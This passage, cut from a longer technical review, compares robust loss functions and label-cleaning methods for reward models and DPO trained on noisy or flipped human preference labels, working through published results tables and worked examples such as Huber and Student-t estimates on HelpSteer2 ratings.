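A large residual's pull on the fit is proportional to |r|^(α − 1). At α = 1 the pull levels off, as with Huber loss, and at α = 0 it falls like 1/|r|, as with t errors. Training has to include the constant that makes the corresponding density integrate to 1, because otherwise the network could reduce its loss by flattening the curve. No such constant exists for α below 0. *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least Squares Solutions* (2023) describes a method that avoids this problem by cutting off the tails and finding α by grid search, so the developer has to choose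 the cut-off distance rather than α.

*Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss* (2026) trains the shape and scale of a redescending loss together with the network's weights. This avoids a separate search, but it doesn't prevent the network from memorising bad ratings. Once it has, their residuals are small and no longer show that the tails are heavy.

The simplest protection is to measure residuals on ratings that the model hasn't trained on. A developer can split the ratings in two, train a model on each half, and compute s from each model's residuals on the other half. After that, Huber loss with k = 1.345 or a t loss with ν around 4 needs no further estimation.

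### Margins that grow during training

Preference pairs have no residual to measure, so the margin takes its place. Margins change in scale during training, which means a loss with fixed settings treats the same pair differently at the start and at the end.

In DPO, the scale also depends on β, the multiplier in the implicit reward. Suppose a language model contradicts a label by 30 units of log-probability relative to the reference model. The margin is −0.3 with β = 0.01, as in RW-DPO's language-model experiment, and −3 with β = 0.1, as in Hölder-DPO's experiments. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, the label's pull would be 96% of the maximum in the first case and 3% in the second. A default value of γ therefore means little unless β is also specified.

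RW-DPO avoids this by dividing each margin by a robust scale. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) subtracts the running average from each margin before dividing by a running standard deviation. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, a pair with a margin of 1 gets a standardised value of −0.5. The method treats that as weak evidence of a flip, although the model ranks the pair the same way as the label. This may be one reason PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels in the comparison with RW-DPO.

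Standardising can't help until the margins contain information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that 17–42% of the labels RW-DPO flagged after one pass through the data were really flipped, compared with 24–50% after two passes. Cho and colleagues start with ordinary DPO and phase in their corrections for the same reason.

Recent methods differ in how they set their tail parameters:

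| Method | Main settings | How researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO, rDPO | flip rate ε | given the true rate in the comparison with RW-DPO |
| RE-PO | starting flip rate, update speed | estimated ε, but reported the best of several settings for one model |
| Hölder-DPO | γ | fixed at 2 |
| RW-DPO | cut-off c, saturation weight | c chosen from three values in one test run, then fixed |
| PLC-DPO | two temperatures, maximum correction, confidence power | fixed within each training recipe |

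Using fixed settings makes a comparison fairer to the other methods, but it doesn't show that the same values suit another dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that the best γ may vary between tasks. Estimating the flip rate doesn't remove the need for a tail parameter. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) infers the contamination rate together with the model's parameters, using the same family of divergences as Hölder-DPO, but that family has its own power setting, γ.

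### Tuning without clean labels

The remaining option is to try several values and compare them on held-out pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which gives more weight to pairs with small margins and less to pairs with large ones, recommends this for choosing its threshold and weight limits. However, held-out labels usually contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, unlike the clean validation labels in RW-DPO's simulations.

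Random flips do less damage to this procedure than one might expect. If a reward model agrees with a share a of the correct labels, and labels flip independently of everything else with probability ε, its expected agreement with the recorded labels is

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

If held-out labels are flipped at random with a probability below one half, a reward model's expected accuracy on them rises with its accuracy on clean labels. Given enough data, the tail parameter that scores best on noisy labels is therefore also the best on clean ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a real advantage of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.2. If two settings disagree on a tenth of the pairs, it takes about 2,800 held-out pairs for this difference to reach two standard errors, compared with 1,000 pairs if the labels are clean.

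The argument works for agreement rates but not for the Bradley-Terry loss. Flipped labels penalise confident predictions under that loss, so a developer who compares settings by held-out loss will favour models that make less confident predictions. A correction can even improve one measure while worsening the other. For numerical ratings, squared error on held-out data has a similar flaw because a few typing errors can decide the comparison, so median absolute error is a better measure.

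Neither measure helps against mistakes that follow a pattern. If annotators favour responses with impressive-looking links, the held-out labels share this bias, and the search will select the tail parameter whose model learns it best. A few hundred pairs that experts have checked carefully can reveal such a bias, but they are too few to separate settings whose scores differ by a point or two.

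## Ratings and strengths of preference

Annotators often score each response or say how much better one is than the other, instead of only picking a winner. These ratings provide the residual that Huber loss and Student-t errors need, so both methods can be used almost unchanged. The gain is limited, however, because rating scales are short and developers often discard the worst ratings before training.

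### Regression on scores

*HelpSteer* (2023) describes a dataset of 37,120 samples in which contractors rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the same scale but had at least three people rate each response instead of one. Their reward model, built on Llama 3 70B, outputs one number for each attribute, and they trained it by minimising the squared difference between each number and the rating. If the model predicts 3.2 for helpfulness and the rating is 1, the residual is −2.2 points. Switching to Huber loss or t errors means replacing only the squared difference.

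Squared error works well on these data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024) collected comparisons of the same responses to test regression against the Bradley-Terry loss. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%, the plain Bradley-Terry loss 91.5%, and a version that gives strong preferences more weight 92.7%. Training first by regression and then with the weighted loss reached 93.7%. Each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so most of these differences are small.

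Other researchers limit the influence of extreme ratings. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) replaces squared error with quantile regression, which for the median amounts to absolute error. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) trains a scorer on quality scores from 0 to 1 with a mixture of Huber loss and a ranking loss, and cites resilience to outlier annotations as the reason for using Huber loss. The threshold matters a great deal on this scale, because no residual can exceed 1. With a threshold of 1, the default in PyTorch, Huber loss would be the same as squared error.

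Researchers also use Huber penalties in the rewards that train language models as graders. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) sets the threshold at a tenth of the score range. *Remedy-R* (2025), on judging translations, sets it at 5 points because human scores are noisy, but gives no reward if the model ranks two translations in the wrong order. The essay-scoring study tested only one threshold, so its results don't show how much the clipping helped.

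### Five ratings of one response

Suppose five annotators rate a response 4, 4, 5, 4 and 0 out of 5. The median absolute deviation, the usual robust estimate of the noise scale, is unusable here because three ratings equal the median of 4, which makes the deviation zero. A developer would have to estimate the noise scale from many responses together. With a noise scale of 1 point, the estimates are as follows.

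| Method | All five ratings | Without the 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.40 | 4.25 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 3.91 | 4.25 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Mean of the three closest ratings | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The Huber estimate is 3.91. The rating of 0 is 3.91 noise scales below it and gets a weight of 1.345/3.91 = 0.34. The other four ratings keep a weight of 1, so the weighted average is 17/4.34 = 3.91. The t estimate gives each rating a weight of 5/(4 + r²). At an estimate of 4, the weight is 1.25 for each 4, 1 for the 5 and 0.25 for the 0, and the weighted average is again 4.

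Both methods remove most of the damage. They differ by 0.09 points, which is small compared with the ordinary error of about 0.45 in an average of five ratings.

The order of the steps matters more. If the developer averages the ratings first, the reward model trains on a target of 3.40, and a model that correctly predicts 4.25 has a residual of −0.85. Averaging also shrinks the noise scale to 0.45, so this residual is 1.9 noise scales. Huber loss gives the target a weight of 0.71, so the typo keeps most of its effect. Developers should apply robust losses to individual ratings, before averaging.

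### What limits the gain

On a scale from 0 to 4, a rating can differ from a prediction within that range by at most 4 points. *Poolwise* (2026) compares single annotators with the others who rated the same HelpSteer2 responses, and reports a reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness. If 62% of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between responses, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and the largest possible error is about five standard deviations.

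If 5% of ratings are that far off in either direction, least squares has 2.2 times the variance it would have on clean data, while Huber loss with the right threshold has at most 1.26 times that clean-data variance. If only 1% are bad, the figures are 1.24 and 1.07, so the choice of loss hardly matters.

Cleaning can reduce the share of bad ratings before training. For HelpSteer2, three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of them needed the extra two. Wang, Dong and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the sample if those still differed by more than 2 points. They and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations in total.

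In the example of five ratings, this rule keeps the three 4s, so training with squared error would use the same target as the t estimate. The rule also discards the 5, which may be a sound opinion. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 at the start of the project to 0.791 at the end. This rise overstates the improvement, because keeping the closest three of five ratings would increase agreement even if people rated at random.

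A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for one trained on the original HelpSteer with the same base model. HelpSteer2 changed the prompts and responses as well as the annotation, so cleaner ratings explain only part of this gain.

Neither Huber loss nor a t model corrects for annotators who use the scale differently. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that inconsistent scores for similar outputs can hurt a model that fits absolute scores. If an annotator rates everything a point too low, the residuals are 1.25 times the noise scale, and Huber loss with k = 1.345 still gives them full weight. Comparing one person's ratings of two responses removes this constant offset, and the HelpSteer2 annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other.

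Skewed ratings create the opposite risk, that a robust loss discounts good data. Coherence in HelpSteer2 averages 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65. If a model early in training predicts the average for every response, a rating of 1 is four standard deviations from its prediction. With that standard deviation as the noise scale, Huber loss gives the rating a weight of 0.33 and a t model with ν = 4 gives it 0.24. But these rare low ratings contain most of what the model could learn about incoherence. Some are surely mistakes, since *Poolwise* puts the reliability of a single coherence rating at only 0.26, but identifying the mistakes takes several annotators.

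### From "slightly better" to a number

Graded comparisons lie between ratings and plain labels. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for either response, which gives a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero for ties, although averaging and rounding their answers sometimes produced one. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% had a consistent preference, so comparisons can reveal differences that the rating scale is too coarse to record.

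Most methods use the strength g, from 1 to 3, to adjust the Bradley-Terry loss. The scaled loss is −g·log σ(m), where m is the margin, so a flipped "much better" label can have a pull of up to 3 instead of 1. Scaling is reasonable only if strong labels are wrong much less often than weak ones. The margin loss, −log σ(m − g), keeps the maximum pull at 1 but requires a larger margin for a stronger preference. Soft labels give the recorded winner a probability such as 95% for the strongest preferences and 65% for the weakest, which is the same as cDPO, the label-smoothing method, with assumed flip rates of 5% to 35%.

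Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a paper from March 2026, instead model how a person chooses a grade. The person forms a noisy impression of the difference in quality, and learned thresholds divide the possible impressions into seven intervals, one for each grade and one for a tie. If a grade's interval runs from a to b, its probability is

σ(b − m) − σ(a − m)

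The loss is minus the log of this probability. Differentiating it gives the upward pull on the margin:

σ(a − m) + σ(b − m) − 1

The pull is zero when the margin is in the middle of the interval, and it levels off at 1 far below the interval and at −1 far above it. Ordinal regression with logistic noise therefore treats a graded label much as Huber loss treats a rating. Replacing σ with the distribution function of a t distribution would make the pull fade toward zero far from the interval.

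The ordinal model also handles the end of the scale better than regression does. If the true margin is 6 and the strongest grade counts as 3, squared error and Huber loss both push the predicted margin down toward 3. The ordinal model does not penalize a large margin this way, because its top interval has no upper limit.

When the model grades every training pair correctly, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together can keep lowering the loss indefinitely, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds. They trained three language models on two HelpSteer datasets and tested each on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of the 12 comparisons. On RewardBench, it beat the scaled, margin and soft-label losses by an average of 1.8, 3.1 and 4.7 points respectively, but in half of the cases one of those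 losses did better.

They also report that the ordinal model's mistakes were much milder than those of a plain Bradley-Terry model, with an average wrong margin of 0.50 instead of 3.83. Much of this difference may only come from scale, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all of the ordinal model's rewards small.

### Shifted and random grades

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted part of the HelpSteer2 training labels in two ways. "Shift" moves a grade one step up or down with equal chance, and "random" replaces it with any of the seven grades. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with symmetric thresholds.

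| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, shift | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shift | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label made no clear difference, but this is a mild test. Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic, although steps up and down largely cancel out. A one-step shift also never reverses a preference, because it can at worst turn "slightly better" into a tie. An annotator who always overstates preferences for the longer response would be a harder test. Each condition had a single training run, and the RewardBench score rose 3.8 points between 75% and 100% shifted labels, which suggests that chance alone can move a score by a few points.

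Random grades are closer to flips. A random grade favours the wrong response with probability 3/7, so corrupting 50% of the labels flips about 21% of the clear preferences and turns another 7% into ties, and RewardBench accuracy falls by 8.6 points. At 25% corruption, which flips about 11%, the paper reports that performance matches the clean baseline. This is true on RM-Bench, but RewardBench accuracy drops by 3.9 points. The experiment didn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the corrupted data, so it doesn't show that grades make a reward model more resistant to flips.

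### Outliers that break the ranking

Research on crowdsourced ranking applied Huber loss to graded comparisons long before reward models for chatbots existed. *Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014) builds on HodgeRank, which finds the scores whose differences best fit the recorded strengths under squared error. It replaces squared error with Huber loss, using the equivalent form that gives each comparison a penalised shift. Outliers can be identified because they contradict the other comparisons.

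In an example with four responses, A, B, C and D have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare every pair. They record every strength of preference correctly except one: they rate C above A by 2 when A should be above C by 2. Least squares then gives A, B and C the same score, with a residual of 2 for the wrong comparison and at most 1 for the others. Huber loss with a threshold of 1 restores the correct order but puts A only 1 point ahead of C. Deleting the wrong comparison and refitting gives the true gap of 2, and Xu, Xiong and colleagues recommend deleting and refitting as a second step to remove the bias in the Huber estimate.

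Without D, the method cannot identify the wrong comparison, because the three remaining comparisons form a loop and their residuals are all the same size.

Their simulations had many loops, with 1,000 comparisons among 16 items, or about eight for each possible pair. When they flipped 20% of the comparisons, the method ranked a flipped comparison as more suspicious than a sound one 99.6% of the time. The figure was 90.3% with 40% flipped and no better than chance with half flipped. The sound comparisons always matched the true order, so there were no near-ties to make flipped comparisons harder to identify.

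Another test used numerical strengths, in this case 346,737 differences in brightness between nearby pixels, to reconstruct an image. A tenth of the differences had errors of ten times the normal noise. The mean squared error was 1.66% for least squares and 0.17% for a less biased relative of the Huber method. The Huber method itself was too slow for so much data. These conditions are ideal for a robust method, because the errors were twice as far out as the worst possible HelpSteer2 rating and there were about 24 comparisons for each pixel.

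*Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) compared the Huber approach, which caps the influence of suspicious comparisons, with methods that drop them. When the methods were given the number of outliers, their accuracy was very similar, but dropping was roughly 20 to 100 times faster. On 3,840 real judgements of video quality, the methods flagged about 716 votes, and their results differed on only one pair of videos, where people had split 17 to 15.

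Reward model datasets rarely have so many comparisons per response, and they have no loops if every response appears in only one pair. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (Fu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by making the score a linear function of the item's features, as in a reward model with a linear final layer. With 600 comparisons of 300 face photographs, a score based on 55 features leaves about 545 independent checks on the labels, compared with 301 when each photograph has a separate score.

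They tested this on judgements of which face is older, using simulated errors and the people's real ages. With about 25% of the labels wrong, their method predicted the order of new faces better than one that looked for outliers without using features. It remained effective when 35% were wrong. The labels recorded only which face was older, coded as 1, so the test provides little evidence about graded strengths. The advantage also depends on having far fewer features than comparisons.

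## What experiments on reward models with wrong labels show

No published experiment appears to have compared a Student-t loss with a Huber-type loss by training the same reward model on wrong labels. The closest evidence compares losses that cap a label's influence on training with one that partly reduces that influence as the label disagrees more strongly with the model. Other experiments discard suspicious labels, or keep the loss and change the model. Almost all of these experiments create wrong labels by flipping recorded ones at random, which is probably the easiest kind of error for a reward model to withstand.

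### How much harm random flips do

Wu, whose participants failed to notice 91% of secretly swapped choices, also measured how swapped labels affect a reward model. The study used the Bradley-Terry loss to train DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped at random. Wu left the test labels unchanged.

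The average margin on the test pairs shrank quickly as more labels were swapped. According to a fitted curve, it halves at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy fell much more slowly. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

Accuracy doesn't show the change because it depends only on the sign of each margin, which random flips leave unchanged in a flexible model. If the model is well calibrated, flipping 15% of labels halves a margin of 3, flipping 24% halves a margin of 1, and no margin needs more than 25% to halve. DeBERTa's result is therefore about what we would expect. Gemma's figure is above the 25% limit, so its margins were either too small on the original labels or too large on the swapped ones. Wu instead suggests that the higher figure reflects the greater robustness of larger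 models.

Smaller margins do no harm if the model still ranks pairs the same way, but with 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Given the 0.9-point drop in accuracy, about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, as judged by the recorded labels. Not all of these changes come from the swaps, since two models trained on identical labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

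Accuracy also reflects the damage. With 50% of the labels swapped, they contained no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The 4.5 points lost with 30% swapped were therefore about a quarter of the model's original advantage over chance. The correlation between scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30%.

### One reward model, four losses

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each of four losses: the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the reward-model versions of cDPO, rDPO and ROPO. As a label becomes less likely under the model, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward margin levels off at a magnitude of 1, much like that of Huber loss. ROPO comes closest to a t model because its gradient shrinks as labels become less likely, although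 never to zero.

The experiments used three preference datasets with 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels flipped at random. The table gives the average accuracy over five tests, three of them on RewardBench. The last row shows results for collaborative reward modelling (CRM), the method the paper proposes.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
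| cDPO | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| rDPO | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| CRM | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

All three alternative losses scored about two points higher than Bradley-Terry with 20% of labels flipped, but fell behind it with 40% flipped. One of the Bradley-Terry results at 40% looks like a copying mistake, because its scores in every category match those for a different dataset with no flipped labels. ROPO still trails Bradley-Terry when that test is left out, but by 3.6 points instead of 5.1.

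ROPO's results with 40% of training labels flipped also depend heavily on the dataset. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, it scored 65.3%, against 62.6% for Bradley-Terry. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, it scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing, against 60.0% for Bradley-Terry. A loss that gives less weight to surprising labels can settle on a poor solution when the signal is this weak. Even a model that is right on 68% of HH-RLHF pairs would match only 54% of the training labels after the flips. But one unlucky training run could also explain the low HH-RLHF score.

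These results give no general reason to prefer a fading pull to a capped one. Hölder-DPO's five-point advantage over DPO at the same flip rate does favor a fading pull, but that experiment measured the responses of trained language models, not the accuracy of a reward model.

### Discarding suspicious labels

CRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and leaves out the pairs that fit worst. It trains two reward models side by side:

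1. Before each pass through the data, sort the pairs by margin, so that training starts with the clearest ones.
2. In each batch, let each model select the 70% or 80% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.

A discarded pair has no influence on training, so discarding is an extreme form of redescending. Step 3 includes the exchange because a model that selects its own training pairs tends to keep the labels that agree with its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on RewardBench, using models trained on HH-RLHF.

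| Version | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model that discards its own high-loss pairs | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| One model, clearest pairs first, nothing discarded | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full CRM | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

At 40% flips, sorting without discarding any labels produced 7.1 points of CRM's 9.9-point gain. Without added flips, CRM's advantage was larger, at 11.1 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable labels already in HH-RLHF, but CRM may simply be a better way to train a reward model. Its results also benefited from the choice of how many pairs to discard. At both 0% and 40% flips, they used the share that gave the best RewardBench result of the four they tried. Discarding 10% or 40% of pairs at 40% flips would have given under 70%.

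The loss under an ordinary reward model is already enough to identify most random flips. With 40% of labels flipped, 78% of the pairs in the top 40% by loss had flipped labels, compared with 83% under CRM. A developer who only wants a list of pairs to recheck therefore gains little from the second model.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, decide what to discard by looking at similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses labels for single responses, not preference pairs. It starts from the cost of matching the label of response i with the model's prediction for response j:

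cost = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(yᵢ, ŷⱼ)

Here z is an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the response), y is the recorded label, ŷ is the prediction and ℓ is the loss. Optimal transport finds the matching with the lowest total cost. SelectiveRM has to match only a share κ of the labels, so it tends to leave unmatched any label that conflicts with the predictions for all similar responses. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus an estimate of the flip rate.

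The experiments used ratings from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, converted to yes-or-no labels, with 20% of the training labels flipped. The reward model was a three-layer network trained on fixed embeddings. The table gives the mean squared error on unflipped test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
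| Best of 15 other corrections | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without the embedding distance | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but its lead over the best alternative was small on the first two. Most of its improvement over ordinary training remained when the embedding distance was removed. The embeddings came from a reward model that had already learned human preferences, which makes wrong labels easier to recognise.

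None of the 15 other corrections was a Huber or Student-t loss. Both losses would have suited the original ratings, but converting the ratings to yes-or-no labels removed the size of each error. Rerunning this experiment with both losses on the original ratings, with some ratings replaced by extreme values, would be an easy way to test them.

### Changing the model instead of the loss

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the remedy is a different final layer. The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) calculates the reward as

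Σ θₖ Φₖ

where θₖ is how strongly a response shows feature k and Φₖ is a weight that all responses share. Neither can be negative, and the model's priors push most of them towards zero. The idea is that a model that relies on few features has less room to learn accidental patterns. The loss is still Bradley-Terry, so a flipped label's pull on the margin is the same as before.

Duan and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was as follows.

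| Model | 40,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs, 25% flipped | 400,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 71.8% | 77.0% | 74.4% |

BNRM leads by about five points with or without flipped labels, so these figures show that it is a better reward model in general, not that it handles flipped labels especially well. Part of the lead may come from uneven tuning, because Duan and colleagues trained BNRM with a learning rate five times that of the baselines. The higher learning rate could also explain why BNRM reached high accuracy so early in training.

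More data can make up for random flips. In the Bradley-Terry row, the ordinary model did slightly better with 400,000 pairs and 25% flips than with 40,000 unflipped pairs. In theory, when labels flip with probability ε, a label on a near-tie provides (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as it would without flips. At 25% flips that is a quarter, so four times as many labels should compensate.

### Flips on clear pairs and flips on close ones

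In January 2024, Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by the average margin of their ten reward models, divided the pairs into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two groups with the lowest margins did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest two groups considerably improved the models trained on them.

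This result was early evidence that wrong labels could be useful after correction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Flipping a label that most of the ten models contradict makes the label agree with them, so the new model partly learns to copy the ten models. GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set, so any preference it shared with the reward models would count as a correction.

Wu swapped 30% of the labels on either the highest-margin or the lowest-margin pairs. Swapping the lowest-margin labels nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while swapping the highest-margin ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model after the lowest-margin swaps and 23% after the highest-margin swaps. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most harm.

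That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If the lowest-margin pairs are near-ties, both labels are about equally likely, so swapping them should change little. If many of these pairs have negative margins, swapping should help, as it did for Wang and colleagues. In Bukharin and colleagues' robot simulations, the flips that ruined the results were those on the clearest quarter of pairs. All of these findings would agree if Wu's two groups were reversed, so the experiment needs repeating before developers rely on it.

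The formulas for the losses show more clearly which one suits each pattern. Under Bradley-Terry, flipping a label removes an upward push of σ(−m) on the pair's margin m and adds a downward push of σ(m), so the total change is 1 at every margin. The table lists this total for other losses. Their scales differ, so the values are best compared along each row.

| Loss | Tie | True margin 1 | True margin 4 |
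|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Huberised, c = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 1.99 | 1.62 | 0.37 |
| Cauchy link | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% flips | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

When flips concentrate on clear pairs, a fading loss such as the Cauchy link or the flip likelihood should do best. It reduces the effect of a flip at a margin of 4 to about a fifth of its effect at a tie, whereas the Huberised loss halves it. This advantage requires enough correct labels on similar pairs for the model to learn the margin. If most of the labels on one kind of pair are wrong, the model learns the wrong preference, and a fading loss then discounts the correct labels.

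When flips concentrate on close pairs, none of these losses protects much, because a label that contradicts a margin near zero isn't surprising. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is a reasonable choice in that case, and more labels per pair are a better use of money. When flips are spread evenly over all pairs, the flip likelihood is the natural choice because it describes exactly that process.

### Artificial flips and human mistakes

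Flip rates of 20% to 40% are common in these experiments, and Zhang and colleagues cite estimates in that range for public datasets. Such estimates vary widely. For HH-RLHF, the strict audit described earlier confirmed errors in 2.2% of test pairs, while Pan and colleagues report that the software Cleanlab flagged 39% of the data. Cleanlab checked twice as many items as there are training pairs, so it seems to have judged each response separately. A poor response can still be the better of two, so a flagged label is not necessarily wrong. Results at 40% flips are a useful stress test, but they probably exaggerate how much a robust method would help on real data.

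The pattern of errors matters more than the rate. Random flips largely cancel out with enough data because they favour no particular kind of response, but human mistakes often favour one kind and don't cancel out. Suppose 70% of annotators are fooled by links that don't work, as Bai and colleagues' workers often were. The correct labels from the other 30% will then fit badly, and a method that discards high-loss pairs will remove them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors look like a consistent preference.

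Random label flips can't reveal this weakness. A better test would flip labels according to a rule that people might follow, such as always preferring the longer response, and check the result against labels from careful experts. *When Human Preferences Flip* came closer to this test by using rule-based flips, but those flips suited the method it was testing.

HH-RLHF's test labels share the biases of its training labels. RewardBench avoids that problem, but its scores can change for reasons unrelated to label quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored 63.6% on the reasoning questions with no added label flips, 70.3% with 20% and 72.5% with 40%. The wrong labels surely didn't improve the model's reasoning, so a gain of a few points from a robust loss could also be accidental.

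### From the reward model to the language model

Developers use a reward model to improve a language model, so its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is only an indirect measure of its value. Wu tested how swapped labels affect best-of-N selection. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The gain from selection fell from 0.335 points with no labels swapped to zero with 50% swapped.

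A 50% swap rate removes all information from the labels, so selection had to fail at that rate, and accuracy would have revealed the problem too. Wu also found that the highest score from every corrupted model rose as the number of candidates grew, and calls this an illusion of optimisation. The highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of eight even if the scores are random numbers, so the rise is not evidence of better quality.

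Zhang and colleagues also used reward models in reinforcement learning. The language model won 74.3% of comparisons when its reward model was trained without added flips and 48.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped. With the flipped labels, a separate reward model's ratings of the responses also declined late in training. The 25.6-point drop in win rate is much larger than the drop in accuracy in Wu's tests, where flips at this rate lowered accuracy by a few points.

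Their results for DPO were less consistent. The table gives the share of comparisons won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Task | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | 71.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| Summaries | 68.5% | 56.0% | 46.5% |

Flipping the same share of preference labels made summaries much worse but apparently improved harmlessness. Neither label accuracy nor reward model accuracy alone could have predicted both results.

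A large improvement in the reward model can also have only a small effect on the language model trained with it. SelectiveRM reduced the test error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 36%. When Pan and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 72.7% to 74.5%. With 2,000 prompts, that difference is about 1.3 standard errors. The gain on a second safety test was larger, from 21.7% to 26.8%. Training lasted only 20 steps, which left the language model little time to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

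Duan and colleagues also trained language models with BNRM, but without flipping any labels. They report that a Llama model's average score on eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 points, but averaging the individual scores gives a rise of 7.5 points, 4.9 of which come from one trivia test.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, explain part of this loose connection. They study regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Whatever method produced the estimates, the regret is at most

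c · (squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α))

where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when the best response usually wins clearly. If the best response often wins only narrowly, the exponent is close to 1/3, and reducing the squared error tenfold lowers the bound by a factor of only about 2.2. With very clear winners, the bound falls almost tenfold. The actual regret can be far below the bound. A reward model that halves every margin has a large squared error but still picks the best response every time, while one that overrates a single terrible response may have a tiny error and pick it.

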